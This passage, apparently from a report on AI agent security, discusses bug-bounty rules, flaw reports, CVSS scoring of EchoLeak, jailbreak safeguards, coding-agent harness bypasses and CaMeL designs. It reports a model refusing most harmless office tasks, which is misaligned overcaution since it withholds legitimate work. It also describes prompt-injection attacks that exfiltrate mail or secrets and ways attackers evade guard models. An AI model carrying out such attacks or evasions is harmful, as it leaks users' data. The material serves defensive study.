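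It's also unclear what counts as one trial. The forwarding flaw works 20% of the time on the tester's mailbox, so it fails the rule if each trial is one e-mail. If a trial is four e-mails and the attempts are independent, at least one works in 59% of trials, and the same flaw qualifies. The success rate also depends on the mailbox, and the same attack that worked 20% of the time on the tester's mailbox worked 4% of the time on another.

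OpenAI may intend the figure only as a rough guide, since it keeps discretion over rewards. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* notes that OpenAI paid for two reports in the first few days, at an average of $500. Two reports are too few to show how strictly it applies the rule.

According to ITPro, a flaw must also have a clear set of recommended steps that would address it, and OpenAI won't pay for suggestions about general product improvement. The forwarding flaw would easily meet this requirement, because the vendor can check recipients in code. An injection that changes a supplier's bank details might work 80% of the time and still not meet it, if the only recommendation is to train the model to resist injections better.

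### Whether rare failures should count

The best argument for a threshold is that it reduces the work of triage. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw at least once, a vendor needs 299 runs if the flaw appears in 1% of runs, 14 if it appears in 20%, and five if it appears in 50%. The vendor can stop early if the flaw appears, but a false report takes the full number of runs. 100 false reports would therefore take nearly 30,000 runs if the vendor had to rule out rates as low as 1%, compared with 500 at a threshold of 50%.

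Vendors have good reason to worry about false and worthless reports. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how Google cut its standard rewards for Chrome because AI tools had made it easy to write detailed reports of little value. Google now favors concise, reproducible reports with clear proof.

Rare successes are also weaker evidence that the attacker's text caused the behavior, because agents make mistakes on their own. Suppose an agent sends mail to a wrong address in 1% of ordinary runs, and in 2% of runs when a supplier's e-mail contains a suspicious passage. A tester would need about 2,300 runs with the passage and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 0% and 20%, a few dozen of each would be enough.

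Attackers, however, can repeat an attack as easily as testers can, so even a flaw with a low success rate can do a lot of harm. A rule based only on that rate also doesn't account for what the attack does. Under such a rule, OpenAI would pay for an injection that adds a silly signature to outgoing mail 60% of the time, if it considered that harmful enough, but not for one that leaks passwords 10% of the time.

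A threshold can even make a weak defence look like a fix. If a new filter lowers an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the flaw drops out of the programme, even though the attacker now needs 2.5 attempts on average instead of 1.7. As models improve, more of the remaining flaws will fall below the threshold. The one weak scenario in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, with a success rate of about 7.5%, is already far below it.

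Conventional software offers a precedent. Security teams accept a race condition as a vulnerability even if most attempts to exploit it fail, and they consider that difficulty when they judge its severity.

The cost of triage is a good reason to make the reporter do most of the runs, but not to ignore rare failures altogether. A vendor can require less evidence to read a report than to pay for it, much as the DEF CON panel offered different prizes for different levels of evidence. If the reporter supplies a test account and a script, the vendor can also automate much of the checking, so 299 runs may cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

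A vendor does not always have to repeat a flaw to know that it is real. The tester's runs took place on the vendor's service, so the vendor's log of sent mail may already prove that the violation happened.

### A report that a stranger could check

Django asks for little more than the versions tested and a proof of concept. For an agent, a stranger needs enough detail to set up the same test and to know what result to expect. The tester's report might contain the following:

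| Part of the report | Entry for the forwarding flaw |
|---|---|
| Violation | The agent sent a customer's mail outside the company |
| Model and version | The exact identifier shown by the service, and the dates of the runs |
| Access route | The vendor's web application, with a business account |
| Settings | Temperature and seed if visible, otherwise "unknown" |
| Tools and permissions | Can read and send mail without approval |
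| Starting state | A copy of the test mailbox with 300 messages, and no saved notes |
| Transcripts | All visible text, tool calls and results from every run |
| Attempts and successes | 20 successes in 100 runs, a number fixed in advance |
| Control runs | No successes in 100 runs without the supplier's passage |
| Judge | A script that looks for outside addresses in the log of sent mail |

With a count of attempts, the engineer can settle much of the question that Google's staff couldn't. Suppose he sets up the test as described and sees no successes in 20 runs. At a reported success rate of 20%, this would happen only about 1% of the time, so he should suspect a difference in the set-up or an error in the report. At a reported rate of 5%, it would happen 36% of the time, so he should keep going. If the tester writes only that the attack "sometimes works", the engineer can't tell whether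 to keep running the test or look for a mistake.

Failed runs belong in the transcripts too. The engineer can use them to check the count, and comparing them with the successful runs may reveal a hidden condition, such as an unread message that was present only when the attack worked. Control runs test whether the agent would have sent the mail without the attack.

When detecting a flaw takes interpretation, the report must describe the judge more fully. If the tester had reported harmful advice instead of a forwarded message, she would have to include the written standard the judge applied, the judge's model and settings, and how many verdicts it gave on each answer. Otherwise, the vendor could reproduce every answer exactly and still get a different success rate.

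The tester can't see the vendor's side of the configuration, but she can record the account and time of each run so that the vendor can look it up. Google planned to explore ways to collect such details automatically while protecting users' privacy. A transcript may contain a whole mailbox, so it is better to use invented mail and a test account. The transcript also contains a working attack, so it should be sent to the vendor privately.

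### FLARE-AI and the missing version number

Most reporting forms don't collect this much information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Their forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in the form from the research organisation MITRE.

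Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Claude, for example, is the name of several model families, each with different versions and modes, and people can use them through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Only two asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to, although vendors said this affects how urgently they must act.

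Longpre and colleagues built their own open-source form, called FLARE-AI, which is unrelated to the fuzzing tool FLARE. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already happened, whether a malicious person could use the flaw, and whether the material involves child sexual abuse. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which later questions appear.

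Only six of the form's fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30. The researchers wanted to keep the form short because reporters give up on long ones, but recipients want more detail. This compromise makes sense for a form that must cover everything from biased answers to stolen data. However, a reporter who fills in only the compulsory fields is unlikely to give the vendor enough information to check a success rate. When the researchers discuss missing details, they concentrate on versions and access routes, which help a vendor set up the right test but not decide how many times to run it.

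FLARE-AI could be more useful for getting a report to everyone who needs it. The bookkeeper's vendor probably rents its model from another company. The vendor can add a recipient check, but only the model's provider can retrain the model, and other products built on it may have the same weakness. Piao and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know which model a product uses or where to send the report. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can send it to several developers and coordinating bodies at once.

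The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. This exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the researchers corrected. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage.

### EchoLeak and severity scores

Once a vendor has accepted a report, it may give the flaw a CVE number. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require an attack to work every time. Dirty COW, a race condition in the Linux kernel, received CVE-2016-5195 even though an attacker normally has to try many times to exploit it.

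The best-known CVE number for an agent is probably CVE-2025-32711, which identifies a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can search a company's e-mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could e-mail an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail while answering the employee's question, it could send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the CVE record in June 2025.

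Microsoft's one-sentence description identifies the flaw as a command injection that allows an outsider to obtain information over a network. It gives neither a model version nor a success rate. Customers didn't need those details because they had nothing to install. But a researcher checking a year later whether the flaw had returned would have much less information than Django's record provides, and could not install the old version of Copilot for comparison.

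Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A CVSS base score combines the harm an attack can do with how easily an attacker can carry it out. Reliability affects the score mainly through a factor called attack complexity, which can only be low or high. It is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

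For EchoLeak, the ease of attack is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

where 8.22 is a constant and the other numbers represent, in order, an attack over a network, low complexity, no need for an account and no action by the victim. High complexity would replace 0.77 with 0.44 and lower the result to 2.22. The harm contributes 4.72 in either case. The formula adds the two parts, multiplies by 1.08 because the attack affects more than the vulnerable component, and rounds up:

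1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) → 9.3

1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22) → 7.5

The choice between low and high attack complexity therefore decides whether EchoLeak is rated critical (9.0 or above) or high. The attacker couldn't control what the employee asked or be sure that Copilot would retrieve the e-mail, which suggests high complexity. But sending another e-mail takes almost no effort, so an attacker could reasonably expect to succeed eventually. Microsoft chose low complexity, which seems sensible for a defender who has to plan for repeated attempts.

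Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, handles this somewhat better because it has a separate factor for attacks that depend on particular conditions, including those that an attacker may have to launch several times against one target. But this factor also has only two values, so an attack that works 40% of the time can get the same score as one that works 0.1% of the time. CVE records have no standard field for the success rate either. A company deciding whether to switch off an agent until the vendor deals with a flaw would have to ask the vendor how often the attack worked, and in how many attempts.

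## What counts as a fix

A customer who hears that a vendor has fixed a flaw in an agent should ask what the vendor means, because the word can cover three different claims:

- The reported text no longer works.
- The technique works less often.
- The harmful action is no longer possible.

A parameterised query makes all three true at once, since the database treats the visitor's text as a value whatever it contains. With an agent, a repair can make one claim true and leave the others false. The vendor of the bookkeeper's agent could respond to the forwarding flaw in at least six ways:

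| Repair | Strongest claim it can support | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase from the tester's e-mail | The reported text no longer works | The same request in other words |
| Rewrite the standing instructions | The technique works less often | Wordings that get round the new instructions |
| Retrain the model | The technique works less often | Techniques missing from the training |
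| Add a filter model | The technique works less often | Text that the filter misjudges |
| Remove the permission to send mail outside the company | The agent can't send mail outside the company | Other harmful actions, such as changing bank details |
| Redesign the agent so that a supplier's text can't choose its actions | A supplier can't add an action to the bookkeeper's task | False information for an action she did request |

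The middle column gives the most each repair could achieve. A repair can easily look better than it is if the vendor tests it only against attacks the vendor already has. Alotaibi and Ahmed found examples of this when they tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks. One safeguard, which blocks text that a model rates as improbable, stopped every prompt that ended in a known attack string but none of 100 prompts that an attacker had written in fluent English.

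Another safeguard adds system prompt instructions that encourage the model to refuse. The instructions cut the success rate of the known string from 32% to 13%. Against an attacker who kept searching for prompts that worked, the success rate was 75% with the instructions and 74% without them. The instructions also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 8% to 39%.

### Three hundred clean runs

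Suppose the vendor has retrained the model since the e-mail worked in 12 of 50 runs (24%). An engineer sends the same e-mail to the retrained agent 300 times, and the agent forwards nothing. If the success rate were still 24%, the chance of this result would be 0.76³⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, so something has changed. By the rule of three, the new success rate is probably below 1%.

Ten clean runs would have been much less convincing, because a useless repair would pass that test 6% of the time. The true rate before the repair could also have been as low as 14%, and then a useless repair would pass 22% of the time.

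The 1% limit applies to that e-mail, sent to that version of the agent with that mailbox and those settings. Even a rate of 1% would give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

A broken test can produce 300 clean runs too. The mail tool may have been down, or the agent may never have opened the e-mail. The engineer can check for this by running the old version in the same set-up on the same day. If the test works, about 72 of 300 runs should forward a message.

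The engineer should also count how often the repaired agent files the invoice, because an agent that refuses to work will never leak anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office tasks when no attack was present. The tasks came from a benchmark for prompt injection, and the researchers suspect that the model associated the setting with attacks, so it might refuse less in a real office. A vendor who reported only the attack success rate would miss these refusals.

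The vendor has to test wordings it didn't use in making the repair before it can claim that the technique works less often. Suppose the engineer uses the 300 runs to test 60 new wordings, five times each, and again sees no success. If each wording is counted once, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/60, so up to 5% of similar wordings might still work within five tries. This limit is weaker than the earlier one, but it applies to a more useful quantity. It also assumes that the 60 wordings are a fair sample of what attackers will write, which nobody can really establish.

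A recipient check in the harness needs a different test. The engineer feeds the stored tool call to the harness once and confirms that the harness blocks the message. Repeating the original e-mail 300 times would not reveal the other ways the agent could send information out, such as a copied recipient, a calendar invitation or a shared folder, so the engineer has to find all of those separately.

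### New attacks and new models

Testing a repair against a fixed set of wordings, however large, doesn't show what happens when an attacker adapts to it. The vendor can't test every wording, as the argument about the incompleteness of language controls implies, so it needs testers who know about the repair and can revise their attacks.

How well a safeguard performs can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best safeguard was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They first tested it against a search that combined stock sentences into new prompts. The search succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time with the guard. They then used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard, even though it tried a median of only 24 prompts per request, compared with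 720 for the search.

With no safeguard, the rewriting attack succeeded only 22% of the time, probably because it tried so few prompts. The guard therefore seems to have stopped very few of its attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard flagged the combinations of stock sentences as jailbreaks, whereas the attacking model rephrased the request itself until it looked harmless. A vendor that used only the first search would have reported a 3% failure rate and chosen to rely on this safeguard.

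An adaptive retest is not conclusive either, since another attacker may have a better method. The retrained models in the PIPETTE experiments, for example, still failed against attack methods they had not been trained on. A vendor can at least publish what the attackers knew, which methods they used and how many attempts they made.

The vendor also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because an update can undo a repair even if the repair itself stays the same. One of the seven safeguards makes several slightly garbled copies of each prompt, runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority, whether the majority refuses or complies. On the same set of attack prompts, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 76% to 54% for Vicuna, but for Llama 2 the rate was 15% without the safeguard and 17% with it.

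The safeguard relies on garbling to disrupt the attack, but Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that garbling may instead disrupt Llama 2's refusals, so that most of the copies comply. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Whatever the cause, a vendor that measured the benefit on Vicuna and then switched to Llama 2 would have been wrong to assume it still had the same protection.

For the forwarding flaw, the vendor could keep the original e-mail, the rewordings and a set of ordinary invoices, and run them all after each update. Unlike Django's regression tests, these need to be run many times and the successes counted, because a single pass means little. The vendor would also need to add new wordings from time to time, since a model may learn the old ones.

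### Adding more layers

Vendors often respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets through both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each misses 10%. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 1% of attacks get through both. If ρ is 0.6, the share is 6.4%. If they always fail together, the second safeguard adds nothing.

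In a study published in August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to measure this overlap. Attacking each safeguard separately shows which harmful requests get through each one, but not whether a single prompt defeats both, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described such safeguards as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different.

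The safeguards don't fail independently, but the study gives no evidence that the safeguards themselves cause the overlap. When each safeguard was attacked separately, the correlations between pairs that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair was clearly above that level. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the average association between these pairs.

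The researchers then ran the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The failures of two safeguards were perfectly correlated, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Two others blocked only 7 and 30, while the guard model blocked 786.

They also attacked the safeguards working together, which is what a real attacker would face. These are the results for Vicuna, using the search that combined stock sentences:

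| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model made no measurable difference to security, since the difference between 3% and 2% could easily be chance, but it more than tripled the refusals. Without the guard, the six layers together let through 57% of attacks. That was a little better than the 65% let through by the best single layer, but worse than the 47% expected from testing each layer separately. Separate testing also underestimated refusals. The full set refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no single layer had refused, because some layers change the prompt or the answer that later layers check.

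These were single-message jailbreaks on two small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. None of the seven safeguards limited an agent's actions. A filter and a recipient check might complement each other much better, because rewording an e-mail can get it past the filter but doesn't affect the check.

### Successive patches to coding agents

A fix in ordinary code can also be too narrow. Elad Meged, the Novee engineer who blames the harness for the flaws he found in coding agents, reported a series of them in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's agent automatically on GitHub projects. He told Help Net Security in July 2026 that Anthropic's patches closed each hole he reported, but that each patch also changed what the harness treated as safe, which showed him where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets by a route that none of the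 earlier patches had closed.

Meged says Anthropic treated him well and paid a bounty in each round, and he doesn't call the patches careless. But he objects to paying for each bypass as a separate bug, because this suggests that the vendor has dealt with a problem when the underlying weakness remains. He wants harnesses to check trust again whenever a later step uses an earlier result.

Public records support part of this account. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool had approved an entire website in advance, including pages that outsiders control. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and Snyk's *Covert Storage Channel Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2026) credits Novee with discovering it. The flaw matches one of Meged's examples of misplaced trust, but the two records cover only this flaw, and the account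 of successive rounds comes from Meged alone.

He also has a commercial interest in it, since he builds agents for automated security testing at Novee. Still, he exposed his claims to scrutiny by demonstrating the attacks live at the Black Hat conference in August, according to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026).

If Meged is right, each patch justified the claim that one route was closed, but not that the agent couldn't disclose a secret. Whoever runs the agent could justify the second claim by keeping the secret out of its reach. Similarly, a recipient check lets the vendor say that the bookkeeper can't send mail to strangers, but not that it can't leak information, which it could still do through a shared folder.

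Google's repair of Gemini CLI, its own coding agent, was broader. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the advisory from April, explains that when the agent ran unattended, it used to trust whatever folder it was working in and load settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the files. Now the operator has to mark the folder as trusted first. The same update makes the harness enforce the operator's list of permitted commands in a mode where it had previously ignored the list's details.

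The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0. The Claude Code flaw scored 6.0, but under a newer version of the scoring system, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Meged praises Google for calling its change an update to the trust model, which acknowledges a design problem. Google changed a default that affected every folder, so the fix doesn't depend on recognising a particular malicious file.

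The change also stops automated jobs that relied on the old default from loading their settings until someone updates them, and some jobs that used commands missing from the list may fail without warning. Google tells operators who handle only trusted material to switch trust back on, and those who handle untrusted material to follow its security guidance before setting the same switch. An operator in a hurry could skip the guidance, which would probably bring back much of the old risk. The list of permitted commands also can't control what a later step does with a command's output, which is the handover that worries Meged.

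### A plan the supplier cannot change

A more ambitious repair is to redesign the agent so that nothing it reads can determine its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper accepts that such an agent cannot do some tasks.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a well-known design of this sort. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and another reads the untrusted text. Suppose the bookkeeper asks a CaMeL agent to file this morning's invoice from a supplier and enter the total in the ledger. The agent would work like this:

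1. The planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but no e-mails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the message, extracts the total, saves the attachment and updates the ledger.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the supplier's message and stores it in a variable, so the planning model never reads the message.
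3. To find the total, the interpreter passes the message to a quarantined model. This model can read text and return a value, but it can't call tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. If it calculates a new value from the total, the record shows that the new value also depends on the supplier's message.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the vendor's policies. One policy might forbid the agent from sending anything derived from the mailbox to a person who isn't allowed to read it.

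If the supplier's message contains an instruction to forward other mail, the quarantined model might return nonsense instead of a total. But that model has no way to send mail, and the program contains no step that does. To get mail forwarded, the supplier would have to add a step to a program that the planning model finished before anyone opened the message.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. It means the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan requires the bookkeeper to approve any invoice above £5,000, a supplier can avoid that step by stating a lower total, but can't create a branch that forwards the bookkeeper's mail.

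The guarantee holds however the attack is worded, even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers. It depends on the interpreter working correctly and on no untrusted input reaching the planning model, not on a success rate.

Policies based on where data came from can also be more precise than a simple permission. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that lets an agent send e-mail also lets it send a plausible e-mail containing secrets. CaMeL can allow a message to an outside accountant but block it if it contains something from the director's private correspondence.

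### Tasks the agent can no longer finish

A plan written in advance can't cover everything an agent might find. Suppose the supplier's e-mail says that the invoice was attached to yesterday's message instead. An ordinary agent would then look for that message. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already handles that case.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a coordinating agent passed work to four specialised agents. Protecting every agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points. The researchers attribute most of the failures to committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes, when an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it returned data for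 different dates and the program continued as normal.

The researchers who tested CaMeL had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write code for results it will never receive. This is a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. They tested CaMeL without security policies, so the 21.6 points don't include any loss from the checks before each tool call.

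Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on those checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking tests. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, and the right policies for a real bank might block fewer legitimate payments. But a vendor who wants protection against data theft as well as injected actions should expect an agent to complete fewer tasks than it would with planning alone.

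The loss is greater when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and their version kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading unprotected agents. The planning model's plans have to cover possible pop-ups, missing buttons and pages that load badly. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was alternatives the agent never used. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, worked on both this study and the one by Peters-Gill and colleagues, so neither is fully independent, but both report substantial losses.

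For the bookkeeper, losing one task in five could mean the agent isn't worth using. Her vendor might use the fixed plan for routine invoices and have the agent stop and ask her about anything unexpected. That would recover some of the lost tasks, but it would take up her time and bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

### What the design leaves open

CaMeL doesn't ensure that the supplier's information is true. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to update a supplier's bank details from the latest invoice, her request authorises the change, even if the account number on it came from a criminal. The vendor would still need a policy that holds such changes until someone confirms them.

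Foerster and colleagues found a related weakness in agents that use a screen. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a routine notice, so that the model reading the screen misreports it and the agent takes the branch the attacker wants. They call this "branch steering". Policies help little because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model to check, but found ways round both defences. These extra checks can only make the attack less likely to work.

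The interpreter can also lose track of where information came from. Garby and colleagues show this with a problem that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. Suppose a program starts with a note that says "the balance is high" and changes it to "low" only if a secret balance is below some threshold. If the balance is high, the program never changes the note, so CaMeL never marks it as depending on the secret. The note stays public, and anyone who receives it learns that the balance is high.

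Garby and colleagues describe a small programming language in which every value carries such a mark, and a computer has checked their proofs that information can't escape the tracking unless the program explicitly allows it. In the AgentDojo banking tests, an agent written in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs cover how information flows within the language, so a vendor would still have to write sensible policies.

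According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies also apply to one step at a time. A rule such as "never pay a new account until someone has confirmed it" depends on the order of several steps, so *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for such rules.

Protection can fail again when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An attacker had hidden text in the database, and the user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague. The coordinating agent's planning model never received the hidden text, but its program put the summary into the third agent's instructions. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Meged found much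 the same mistake in coding agents, where one part of a system accepts another part's output without checking where it came from.

The proposed fix is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's program can use the data without showing it to the planning model. The researchers tested this on 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with the new arrangement. The new arrangement completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to the new defence, and GPT-5.5 had resisted all of them without any protection. The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, so it doesn't yet extend to agents that share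 a memory or write to one another freely.
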